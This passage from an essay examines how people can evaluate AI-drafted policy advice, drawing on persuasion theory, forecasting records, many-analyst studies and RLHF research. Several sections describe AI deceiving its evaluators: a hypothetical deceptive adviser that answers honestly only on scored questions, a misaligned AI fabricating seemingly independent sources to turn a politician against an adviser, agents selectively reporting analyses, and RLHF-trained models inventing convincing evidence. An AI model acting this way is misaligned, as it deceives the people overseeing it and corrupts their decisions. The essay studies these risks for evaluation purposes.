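Plato gives the classic objection to trusting an audience in *Gorgias*. Gorgias, a famous teacher of public speaking, says he has often persuaded patients to accept medicine or surgery when his brother, a doctor, could not. He then claims that if an orator and a doctor competed before a city's assembly for the job of physician, the orator would win. Socrates gets him to admit that this works only on people who know no medicine, and concludes that someone ignorant of a subject can persuade such an audience better than someone who knows it.

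In the first story the persuasion is useful, because the doctor has already worked out what the patient needs. In the second, the same skill gets the wrong person appointed. An audience that knows no medicine might find both speeches equally good.

Some of Aristotle's argument still holds. The patient knows where it hurts, and the assembly can decide whether the city should pay for a physician. But its members can't tell from the speeches which candidate knows how to treat a fever, so they would do better to ask how each candidate's previous patients fared.

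Gorgias had the skill to persuade but no medical knowledge. A leading AI model may have both, and experiments have found that conversations with AI can shift people's political views. If a health ministry asks such a model to explain a good vaccination plan, the combination is useful, as it was for Gorgias's brother. But the model may write just as well about a question it doesn't know enough to answer, and a reader who doesn't know the subject will have trouble noticing.

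### Overestimating one's understanding

Readers may also think they understand a policy when they don't. People often overestimate how well they understand everyday things. *Broad Effects of Shallow Understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) describes the usual test, in which people rate how well they understand something such as a zip, try to explain how it works, and then rate themselves again. The second rating is usually lower, because trying to explain shows them what they don't know.

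In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013) asked 198 Americans to rate how well they understood six policy proposals, including a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions. Each participant then explained how two of the policies would work and rated their understanding of those two again. The average rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a scale from 1 to 7.

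Their positions on the policies also became slightly more moderate. The average distance from neutral, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 1.41 to 1.28. In a second experiment, participants who listed reasons for their position instead of explaining how the policy worked did not become more moderate. Fernbach and colleagues suggest that people can give reasons based on values, hearsay or general principles without knowing much about the policy, whereas explaining how it works makes them face what they don't know.

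Later researchers confirmed only part of this. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, Crawford and Ruscio (2021) ran three preregistered replications with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again said they understood less after trying to explain a policy, but their positions did not become more moderate. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024) also failed to replicate the moderation in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*. According to FORRT, a group that catalogues replications, Walker and colleagues found that positions were more extreme when people set out their understanding of a policy.

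There is fairly good evidence that people overrate their understanding, but poor evidence that discovering this makes them more moderate. Participants' ratings of their own understanding also fell only modestly, and these ratings don't show how much participants knew or whether they would have spotted a mistake in a draft.

The finding that held up still gives evaluators reason for caution. A legislator may read a clear summary of a carbon market and think she understands it until she tries to explain to a colleague what happens when a factory runs out of permits. The failed replications suggest that discovering this gap may not by itself change her vote, but she would at least know what to ask about. Because an AI's draft already includes an explanation, she may never try to give one herself.

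Writers can take advantage of this gap in understanding. *The Knowledge Illusion*, published by Braver Angels, a US group that works to reduce political hostility, quotes a book in which Steven Sloman and Philip Fernbach argue that advocates often talk about values to hide their ignorance of how a policy works. Suppose an AI drafts a campaign letter that opens with the claim that every child deserves a warm home. Readers are entitled to judge that claim for themselves, and most will agree with it. They may then feel that they also agree with the insulation scheme in the next paragraph, even though it might not make any homes warmer.

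### Testing the argument on the library memo

Councillors and residents are well placed to judge the library memo's claim that a night outdoors in January does more harm than a pothole. They can also see, without special training, that the actual choice is between some number of nights indoors and £180,000 worth of road repairs.

Careful readers can also check part of the reasoning, even if they have never visited a shelter. The memo counts the nights on which shelters turned people away and predicts that opening the library will halve that number. But the library adds no beds to the shelters, so the number will fall only if some people go to the library instead of a shelter, and the memo gives no reason to expect that.

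If the councillor sends the memo back, however, the AI can add a sentence saying that a third of shelter users in other towns preferred the library. The reasoning then holds together much better, but it depends on a new factual claim that could be false, and she can't check that claim by rereading the memo.

Checking the 41 nights still takes a call to the shelters, but some residents know relevant facts that the AI doesn't. A man who slept outdoors last winter may say that he never tried the shelters because they wouldn't take his dog, so he isn't in their records. Dewey hoped public discussion would uncover this kind of trouble. Residents' experience is an advantage policy has over algebraic geometry, where most people have none to contribute. But the council can't tell from one man's account how many others were in his position.

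The argument that people can judge a policy draft for themselves is weakest for its predictions. Residents can't observe next winter any more than the AI can. They can say whether they would use the library, and the council should ask them, but they may be wrong about that too.

### Judging a shoe before wearing it

Aristotle's and Dewey's examples all involve finished things that people use, such as a house, a rudder or a shoe. A policy draft is more like a builder's plans, in which many people would miss faults that they would notice once they lived in the house.

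The comparison therefore gives more support to letting people judge a policy's results than to letting them judge a draft. Aristotle was partly discussing whether citizens should hold officials to account after they had acted, when there are results to judge. Dewey wanted governments to treat policies as working hypotheses, watch what happened and revise them. Waiting for results also has problems, since the harm from some policies takes decades to appear and people often can't tell which law is causing it.

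People can judge a draft much better if they have lived under something similar. Suppose a draft rule requires anyone claiming a disability benefit to post an original birth certificate within ten days. A woman who has claimed before may see at once that people will miss the deadline, because she remembers how long it took to get a replacement certificate. An official who has never made a claim might find the rule reasonable. Nobody has this kind of experience with a policy unlike anything tried before, so readers may have little to go on except the draft's own description of life under it.

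## What policy outcomes reveal, and how slowly

Suppose the council approves the library memo and opens the building overnight from December to February. By March the shelters have turned people away on 20 nights instead of 41, almost exactly the halving the adviser predicted. But the library may not have contributed to the drop, because the winter may have been mild, or a church may have put out camp beds in January. To find out, the council has to estimate how many nights the shelters would have turned people away if the library had stayed closed overnight.

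### Ways to test a policy

The easiest way to estimate the library's effect is to compare this winter's number with last winter's, which the council can do because the shelters already keep logs. But the difference also includes the effects of everything else that changed between the two winters, such as the weather.

A pilot tries the policy on a small scale. If the council opens the library for two weeks in December, it will soon learn whether the staff can cope and whether anyone comes. It will learn less about attendance over a whole winter, because people take time to hear about the opening. Councils also tend to pick a well-run building for a pilot, and others may not be as well run.

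In a natural experiment, researchers look for places where an accident decided who got the policy. A burst pipe might close one town's library all winter while a similar town's stays open. The closure didn't depend on the town's homelessness figures, so comparing the two towns is fairer than comparing a town that chose the policy with one that didn't. The researchers still have to argue that the towns were otherwise alike and wait for a suitable accident.

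A randomised trial creates a comparison deliberately rather than relying on accidents. Forty willing towns could draw lots, with 20 opening their libraries this winter and the other 20 waiting a year. A mild January would then affect both groups about equally. Researchers tested the heart drugs this way, but trials are harder to run with towns than with patients. There are far fewer towns, and people may walk from a town with a closed library to one with an open library, which makes the effect harder to measure. If a country has a single pension system, there are no separate systems to assign by lot.

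A chemist who doubts a result can repeat the reaction the next day with the same ingredients, but the council can't repeat January under the same conditions, because rents and shelters will be different next winter. Residents may also disagree about whether to measure success by the number of nights when shelters were full, the number of people sleeping in doorways, or the number of complaints from library staff. The council can choose a measure in advance, but opponents of the policy don't have to accept it.

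Some science has the same problems. Epidemiologists, for example, can't rerun an epidemic. There are also policies that are easy to test. A tax office can send two versions of a reminder letter to randomly chosen people and compare how many people pay in each group.

### Nudges in journals and in government

Governments have run many trials of this easy kind, including trials of nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented, such as a clearer form or a timely reminder. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) collected 126 randomised trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two of the largest government "nudge units" in the United States. They compared these with nudge trials published in academic journals.

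The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal studies and by 1.4 points in the government trials.

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the difference to selective publication, which small trials made worse. A small trial gives an imprecise estimate, so its result looks impressive only if the estimate happens to be large. If journals mostly publish impressive results, the published average is too high even when every trial is conducted honestly. Most of the remaining difference came from the kinds of nudge tested.

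An AI could predict a large effect, cite a dozen real papers and describe each one correctly. An evaluator who looked up every reference would find no errors, but the prediction could still be several times too high.

### When experience teaches good judgement

An earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Linos (2020), also compared the government results with people's predictions. Most forecasters expected the nudges to work better than they did, but the predictions of people who ran nudges for a living closely matched the results.

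Their success fits an account of expertise by two psychologists who had expected to disagree. Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgement, and Gary Klein studied how experienced people make good decisions at work. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough to predict and the expert has had a real opportunity to learn its regularities. Larrick and Feiler add in a handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, that experts also need immediate and accurate feedback.

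A regular environment can still involve a lot of luck. Good poker players lose many hands, but they play enough to learn which bets pay. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow learns within a day whether the forecast was right. But an official who redesigns a pension scheme may have retired before anyone draws a pension from it, and by then later governments may have changed the rules.

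The people who ran nudges had unusually good conditions for learning because they repeatedly tried similar things and counted the results, though the comparison didn't test whether this was why they predicted well. Most policy work offers much less practice. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay on using AI to improve what people know, argues that building technology usually comes with better feedback than developing policy.

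The evaluator needs feedback too. An official who approves AI drafts for ten years will get better at spotting bad ones only if she finds out which were bad.

### How many cases it takes

Suppose a ministry knows that its usual advisers are right about 60% of the time, and someone offers it an AI that is supposed to be right 70% of the time. The ministry decides to keep score. It wants a test that an adviser who is really right 60% of the time would pass by luck no more than one time in 20, and that a 70% adviser would pass four times in five. Statisticians call this a one-sided 5% test with 80% power. The number of cases it needs is roughly

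$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

Here p₀ is 0.6 and p₁ is 0.7. The two z values, taken from the normal distribution, are 1.645 for the one-in-20 limit and 0.842 for the four-in-five chance. The top of the fraction is 1.19 and the bottom is 0.1, so n is 11.9 squared, or about 142.

A laboratory that resolves 20 cases a day would have its answer in about a week. A ministry that resolves five a year would need about 28 years. The wait depends heavily on how much better the new adviser is:

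| New adviser's true accuracy | Cases needed to tell it from 60% | At 20 cases a day | At 5 cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | less than a day | about 3 years |
| 80% | 33 | about 2 days | about 7 years |
| 70% | 142 | about a week | about 28 years |
| 65% | 583 | about a month | about 117 years |

A ministry could therefore recognise a brilliant adviser fairly soon, but would hardly ever notice one that was only somewhat better than the last.

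These figures are optimistic because they assume that the ministry already knows the 60% figure exactly. If it had to estimate both advisers' accuracy, it would need about 281 cases for each. The figures also assume that every case ends in a clear right or wrong and that the cases are independent. If all five of a year's predictions depend on whether there is a recession, the ministry learns little more from five than from one. Developers also replace their leading models within months, so a 28-year record would describe a system that had been out of use for decades.

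### Seventy-three teams and one dataset

Once results arrive, analysts can disagree about them even more widely than the teams who studied football referees did. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, gave 73 teams the same survey data from 31 countries and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for government social policies. The organisers tried to remove any motive for a striking result by making everyone who finished a co-author, whatever they found, and by having the teams submit their plans before running their analyses.

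The teams produced 1,253 statistical models. A little more than half of the estimates were indistinguishable from zero, about a quarter were clearly negative and 16.9% were clearly positive. The teams reached 89 conclusions in all, because some drew separate conclusions for two measures of immigration. They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and judged in 12 that the data could not test it. Breznau and colleagues recorded 107 common choices the teams had made, but these choices and the researchers' characteristics together explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates.

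Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that the teams had tested several hypotheses. The surveys asked about jobs, health care, pensions and other policies, and immigration might affect support for only some of these. That probably accounts for some of the spread. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to recreate a common situation in social science, where researchers have a given hypothesis and data that seem suitable for testing it. Ministries are often in this situation too. A minister may ask whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state without saying which policies she means, so her analysts have to choose.

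Researchers also disagree about whether the teams' politics affected their results. The original study found no significant link. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalyzed the experiment and concluded that pro-immigration teams had found more positive effects and anti-immigration teams more negative ones. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, traced this to a coding error that had dropped 80 data points from four teams, and reported that correcting it made the link statistically insignificant. Borjas and Breznau rejected the criticism in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl* (2026). The claim of political bias among these teams currently looks weak, but their results clearly differed.

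### AI analysts and their instructions

With AI, researchers can repeat this kind of experiment cheaply and change one thing at a time. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) ran 4,946 analyses with four AI models on three datasets. They kept some instructions neutral, described the hypothesis as plausible or implausible in others, and in others asked the AI to look for analyses that supported it. In the most extreme instructions, they openly encouraged it to keep trying until something worked.

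The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between the most sceptical and the most extreme instructions by 34 percentage points on a question about television news and political views, and by 66 points on data from a randomised trial of AI help for programmers. Random assignment had made the trial's two groups of tasks comparable, but the analysts still had many choices about how to compare them.

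A second AI audited every analysis and rejected about a third, including 57% of those with the most extreme instructions and 23% of the neutral ones. Instructions still shifted the results among the analyses that passed. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, found that giving AI agents an opinion could change the result they reported. They gave each agent a short paragraph of opinion for or against immigration and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The agents had to answer the same question as Breznau's teams, which was how immigration affects support for welfare. Each agent ran 100 analyses in batches of ten, looking at the results after each batch, and then chose one analysis to report. Agents given the pro-immigration paragraph tended to report that immigration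 raised support for welfare, while those given the anti-immigration paragraph tended to report that it lowered support.

After the first ten analyses, the two groups had almost the same results. Their results diverged as the agents kept searching, and diverged further when each agent chose what to report. Both kinds of agent found small negative effects in simple models. One kind treated this as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and moved to a more complicated model. When Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare, the gap between the groups shrank by more than half but did not disappear.

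The long search may explain why a stated belief had more effect here than in the experiment by Bertran and colleagues, since an agent with 100 results has more chances to find one that supports the belief. Neither experiment tested this explanation directly.

Reviewers had trouble telling that anything was wrong. Across this and three other questions, 86% of 160 reports passed an AI review for serious errors. Three human experts read a summary of each of 40 of these reports, and a majority passed 31 of them. Each analysis was defensible taken alone. The problem was how the agent had picked it, which the summary did not show. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68, so an advocate could commission dozens in a morning and submit the one that best supported their position.

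Miao and colleagues propose using the same cheapness to expose this. They collected 4,392 acceptable analyses of the immigration question from their agents and asked how unusual any reported result was among them. If T is the result of an analysis picked at random from the collection and t₀ is the reported result, their "m-value" is

$$m = 2\min\{\Pr(T\le t_0),\ \Pr(T\ge t_0)\}$$

An m-value of 0.03 puts a result among the most extreme 3% of the collection. Of the results that human teams had reported, 13.5% fell in the most extreme 5%. The whole collection cost about $100, so a ministry could afford one for any important question. But an m-value measures only how typical a result is of what these agents tried, and an unusual analysis may be the only one that handled the data properly.

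### Forecasts that resolve soon

People who are more hopeful about checking policy advice have a good reply to the 28-year wait to see how the ministry's policies turn out. The ministry can ask the adviser hundreds of questions that will be settled soon, such as what next month's unemployment figure will be or whether a bill will pass by June, and see how often the adviser is right. This is an independent check because the adviser's eloquence can't change the unemployment figure.

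Forecasting tournaments already do this on a large scale. Metaculus, a forecasting website, scored bots on 297 questions about events between January and May 2026, more than twice the 142 cases in the calculation. One question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter.

The bots have improved quickly. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals finished ahead by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot. The bots also varied a good deal in quality, and a team of all 274 finished about 12 points per question behind the professionals.

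Other comparisons had similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that AI had probably matched superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, on the institute's own test. In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

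A bot's record in a forecasting tournament is better evidence of judgement than most ministers have about their human advisers. An official who has never scored forecasts could learn a lot from doing so for one season. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that tournament questions are short-term, which limits what anyone can conclude from the results. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. A bot that is good at predicting next quarter's car deliveries may be bad at predicting what a new car tax would do in ten years.

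Policy questions also differ in form from most tournament questions, which are about whether something will happen. A council wants to know what will happen if it opens the library. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports that AIs did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he interviewed expected gradual improvement but thought AIs were still behind the best human forecasters.

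Even a correct conditional forecast may not tell the council what it needs to know. The council is more likely to open the library in a hard winter, when more people sleep outdoors anyway. An adviser could therefore say, correctly, that if the library opens, more people will probably be sleeping outdoors, and a careless councillor might conclude that opening it makes things worse. The councillor wanted to know how opening the library would change the number of people sleeping outdoors in the same weather. No tournament can score that answer, because nobody can observe the same winter both with the library open and with it closed.

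### Grading strategic advice

Alexander describes a plan at the Forecasting Research Institute to test AIs on Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can save a game, change one decision, and play it forward many times from the same point, which they can't do with a real policy. They can then compare the effects an AI predicted with the effects the decision had. This would directly measure the skill a policy adviser needs, though the game's people are much simpler than real ones.

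In *6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, Ozzie Gooen suggests several ways to test AIs that give broad strategic advice, including strategy games and having the AI predict what particular experts would say about a question after long thought. The predictions can be scored as soon as the experts have finished thinking, but this test rewards agreement with the experts, who may be wrong. A reader of the essay doubted that people could test such advice well enough to feel confident using it. Gooen agreed that testing is difficult, but replied that people should arguably be just as suspicious of most human advisers.

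Another proposal is to have whichever AI people trust most in ten years grade today's advice, and to have forecasters predict that grade now. The ministry would have a predicted grade without waiting. But the future grader would have to work out what would have happened under advice that nobody took, which it could not have observed either.

Researchers can test an AI's forecasts on more cases by using past events than by waiting for new ones. Forethought suggests training an AI without any data from the last three or even 30 years, then asking it to predict what happened in that period. Researchers could then check decades-long forecasts in an afternoon. Keeping later information out of the training data is difficult, since a newspaper article dated 2019 may contain a correction from 2021. Forecasting companies already do a modest version of this by re-running their bots on past events with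 only the information available at the time.

Forethought expects too little data to learn directly from forecasts more than a year ahead. It proposes studying forecasts one to twelve months ahead to find which kinds of argument tend to be reliable, then trusting those kinds over longer periods. It also proposes a harsher test, in which one group deliberately makes an AI as subtly misleading as possible and researchers see whether the people it advises notice. If those people end up with terrible forecasts, a good record on ordinary questions would offer little protection against a deceptive AI. Such an AI could answer honestly whenever it predicted that its answer would be scored, and mislead on the rare, important question that nobody could score.

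Forecasters may also all be wrong at once when events have few precedents. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in summer 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. He cites this as one example of leading forecasters underestimating AI progress every year. Some experts see no special problem, he adds, because even good forecasters are sometimes wrong and these misses may share one cause. A policy for something equally new would rely on the same kind of forecasts.

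### Policies nobody adopted

All these records leave out most of the options a government considers. If the council opens the library, it will never learn what the same £180,000 would have done as rent support. The record therefore can't show whether an adviser who recommended rent support was right.

Policy outcomes test only the advice that people follow, which distorts an AI's track record. If a cautious council accepts only an AI's safest suggestions, the AI will seem more reliable than it is, and its record won't show whether its boldest suggestions would have failed badly or done enormous good.

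A good warning can even count against an adviser. Suppose an AI warns that the river will flood the high street within five years, and the town raises the embankment. When the river rises, the street stays dry, and a resident who remembers only the warning and the cost of the work may conclude that the AI was wrong. The town could record the forecast as conditional, saying that the street will flood if nobody raises the embankment, but since the town did raise it, nobody can tell from the outcome whether the forecast was right.

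Trials supply a small part of the missing evidence. When 20 towns wait a year for their overnight libraries, researchers can see what happens without one. Trials work only for policies that somebody is willing to try and able to withhold for a while, which excludes going to war, joining a currency or writing a constitution. On those questions, the council or the cabinet has to judge the untried options mainly from what an adviser has written about them.

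## Why output aimed at the evaluator weakens the check

An evaluator who has little to go on besides a written case has to ask why she finds it convincing. Suppose an adviser sends her a memo proposing a plan to reduce homelessness. If the adviser knows a lot about homelessness and nothing about her, a convincing memo is fairly good evidence that the plan is good. But if the adviser also knows what tends to convince her, she may be responding to the way the memo appeals to her rather than to the plan's merits.

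### The city transit audit

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. Its developers think it is probably safe but aren't sure. They run it on data from a made-up city, then from much stranger ones. Each time it produces a reasonable-looking network, with arguments and figures to support the design. The developers must then decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

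Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the design more if the AI had no human model. Such an AI could still get the passenger numbers wrong, but it couldn't work out which mistakes the developers would overlook. An AI with a human model aims partly for a good network and partly for one the developers will approve. Where the two differ, the developers can't tell from their own approval which one they have. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as losing an independent audit.

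An AI that aims its output at the evaluator is like a student who prepares for an exam by studying past exams instead of the subject. A good mark shows that the student can pass exams, and the higher the mark, the less it reveals about the student's knowledge of the subject.

Removing the human model doesn't solve the problem completely, because developers will fix the flaws they see and run the system again, and over many rounds they will tend to keep versions whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker because it acts only during an audit, while an AI with a human model can aim at approval all the time.

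Advocates can create a similar pressure just by asking for more drafts. If a position is wrong, every draft in favour of it is bad. Suppose a careful reader accepts one bad draft in ten, and her mistakes on different drafts are independent. An advocate who tries 20 drafts on readers like her then has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes.

### What a reader's approval is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much is at stake. Suppose a ministry receives 1,000 drafts, of which 200 are good. Its reader accepts 90% of the good drafts and 10% of the bad ones, so she accepts 180 good drafts and 80 bad ones, and 69% of the drafts she accepts are good. In general, if g is the share of drafts that are good, a is the chance that she accepts a good one, and b is the chance that she accepts a bad one, then

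$$\Pr(\text{good}\mid\text{accepted})=\frac{g\,a}{g\,a+(1-g)\,b}$$

Now suppose the writers learn what she likes, and she starts accepting 60% of the bad drafts. She reads as carefully as before and still accepts 90% of the good ones. But she now accepts 480 bad drafts, so her approval raises the chance that a draft is good from 20% to only 27%, compared with 69% before.

The ministry then adds an independent test, which passes 90% of good drafts and 5% of bad ones.

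| | Good drafts accepted (of 200) | Bad drafts accepted (of 800) | Share of accepted drafts that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary drafts, reader only | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Drafts aimed at the reader, reader only | 180 | 480 | 27% |
| Drafts aimed at the reader, reader and test | 162 | 24 | 87% |

The last row assumes that the test catches the bad drafts that fooled the reader as often as it catches other bad drafts, and that it rejects the good drafts she accepted no more often than other good drafts. If this is false, the damage is limited as long as the test passes only 5% of all bad drafts. In the worst case, all 40 bad drafts that pass the test also fooled the reader, and all 20 good drafts that fail it are ones she accepted. The ministry then accepts 160 good drafts and 40 bad ones, so 80% of the drafts it accepts are good.

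It would be more serious if the 5% figure stopped being true. The ministry presumably measured it on ordinary drafts, and writers may learn to write drafts that pass the test too. A second reader with the same tastes as the first might accept every draft the first accepts, in which case the ministry would stay at 27% however many such readers it hired.

The check can also weaken when several sources that seem to confirm a claim all trace back to the same AI. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an imaginary politician whose AI wants to turn her against a longtime adviser. Her chief of staff has noticed the adviser's absences, a think tank has criticised his record, and constituents have written in to complain. All of her half a dozen sources trace back to the AI, so she should count them as roughly one.

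Adding an AI reader may not help much if the writer can tailor the work to that reader too. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) tested whether AI models could recognise false claims that came with fabricated evidence. On the hardest claims, GPT-5 was right 95% of the time without the fabricated evidence. This fell to 39% after one round of work on the evidence and to 25% after five. Newer models may do better, but a good record on ordinary documents doesn't show how an AI reader will cope with documents written to fool it.

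Readers can learn about persuasion strategies too. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), researchers taught an AI about these strategies, and its false claims became more believable. Briefing the readers about the same strategies more than cancelled the gain. The readers in this test were AI simulations, so it isn't clear that people would benefit as much.

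Knowing about people can also improve the drafts themselves. For example, an AI that understands why some people avoid shelters will probably write a better shelter policy. If this raised the number of good drafts from 200 to 600, and the reader still accepted 60% of the bad ones, she would accept 540 good drafts and 240 bad ones. Good drafts would then make up 69% of those she accepts, the same share as before. With these numbers, the AI's knowledge of people has to triple the share of good drafts just to offset the weaker check, and the ministry still accepts three times as many bad drafts as it did at the start.

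### Choosing which evidence exists

An adviser can influence a decision without lying or exploiting any weakness in the reader's reasoning. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how, using the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

Suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and both the prosecutor and the judge know this. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, so she convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The law makes the prosecutor report everything the investigation finds, but the prosecutor decides what to investigate. Kamenica (2019) points out in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* that a prosecutor can choose whether to order a DNA test or call an expert witness.

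With no investigation, the judge acquits all 100 defendants. With one that always reveals the truth, she convicts only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones, which makes 30 guilty people and 30 innocent people. When the judge sees that result, she knows the chance of guilt is exactly one half, so she convicts. She convicts 60 of the 100 defendants, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

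The judge reasons correctly, but the investigation doesn't increase the number of verdicts she gets right. If she had acquitted everyone, she would have been right about the 70 innocent people. With the investigation, she is right about the 40 people she acquits and 30 of the 60 she convicts, which is also 70.

Policy advisers can often choose how their proposals are tested. An adviser who wants the library to open overnight can suggest running a pilot in the best-run building, or counting visitors instead of counting the nights when the shelters were full. Even if the adviser then publishes every number accurately and the council allows for the adviser's motives, the council may still approve many plans that don't work.

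Registering a study in advance is only a partial defence. Kamenica and Gentzkow give registered drug trials as a real example of their model, because the researchers must fix the design publicly and can't easily hide the result. Registration therefore holds sponsors to the same honesty as the prosecutor, but it doesn't stop them from registering a trial that is likely to come out in their favour. The makers of the heart drugs that turned out to increase deaths, for example, could have registered heart rhythm as the main outcome and honestly reported a success.

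An experiment is a much stronger check when the author of the claim doesn't control its design. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis had this advantage because other people wrote the formal statement before anyone had a proof. A council could get some of the same protection by making its own choice of building and measure.

Even a small test of the evaluator's own can help a lot. The prosecutor's investigation leaves the judge exactly undecided about the people she convicts, so any further information is useful to her. Suppose she orders a test that clears half of the innocent defendants and none of the guilty ones. Then 15 of the 30 innocent people go free, and she gets 85 verdicts right instead of 70. (A prosecutor who expected this would design a different investigation.)

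Kamenica and Gentzkow also consider a lobbyist who pays for a study to influence a politician. In their example, the lobbyist should fund either a study that reveals everything or no study, depending on how closely the lobbyist's interests match the politician's. In practice, industry-funded studies often seem to favour the industry. Kamenica and Gentzkow suggest that the intended readers may not be fully rational, that lobbyists may distort the results afterwards, or that real lobbyists' interests differ from those in the example.

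*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) found that larger models' choices of what to reveal were closer to what the theory predicts. But in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), human and AI persuaders made misleading but true statements without also making false ones in only 51 of 3,563 conversations. A fact-checker would therefore have had a false statement to catch in nearly all the conversations with misleading statements.

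### What a biased adviser can credibly say

The prosecutor's success depends on committing to an investigation before knowing what it will find. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) notes that AI advisers usually can't do this, because they answer after seeing the relevant facts and nobody can verify that they are following a fixed rule about what to disclose. Economists model this situation differently, as cheap talk, in which the adviser can say anything without penalty.

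For example, suppose the right grant for the library is equally likely to be any amount from nothing to £100,000. The adviser knows the right amount but always wants the council to pay £12,000 more, and the council knows this. If the adviser names an exact figure, the council will subtract £12,000. The adviser will expect that and add more, so the council soon learns nothing from exact figures.

In the model, the adviser can credibly say only whether the right amount is above or below £26,000. The council then pays the middle of the range, which is £13,000 for a low answer and £63,000 for a high one. If the right amount is exactly £26,000, the adviser wants £38,000, halfway between the two payments. Below that point the adviser prefers the low payment and above it the high one, so the adviser has no reason to lie. With a bias of only £1,000, the adviser could credibly say which of seven ranges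 contains the right amount.

A fully rational council that knows about the bias isn't fooled, but it gets much less detail than the adviser could have given. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that when the receiver is fully rational, no other form of communication gets the sender a better result than the one they model. So 60 convictions is the most any prosecutor could get from that judge.

These results are fairly reassuring for an evaluator who reasons perfectly and knows what the adviser wants, but people who use AI often don't know what its training has led it to aim for. A council can guess why a bus company wants a subsidy, but has no comparable way to guess which way an AI's memo is biased.

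### Training on human approval

One possible bias comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. If the raters miss certain mistakes, the training does not penalize those mistakes and may reward them.

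Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could run it and write their own tests.

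After RLHF, the models were hardly any more accurate, but people accepted more of their wrong answers. In the reading task, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% when the training used ratings collected for that task, and from 46.7% to 70.2% when it used ratings from a general chatbot website. In the programming task, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Evaluators spent at least as long on the post-RLHF outputs, so laziness doesn't explain the increase.

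The trained models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed all the simple tests the evaluators wrote.

Experiments by Wen and colleagues were for a while perhaps the clearest evidence that ordinary training could produce misleading output, but that evidence now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report major bugs in the code, which they say made the training unrealistic and very easy to game. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. Wen has defended the setup as realistic. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback gives models an incentive to mislead people, but the original figures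 are no longer good evidence of how much misleading output ordinary training produces.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compared ordinary models with versions trained to sound warmer. When users stated a false belief, the warm versions had an error rate 11 percentage points higher. Many people like a warm manner, so training a model to please users might have some of the same effect. But the researchers trained for warmth directly, and they didn't test whether readers would notice the errors.

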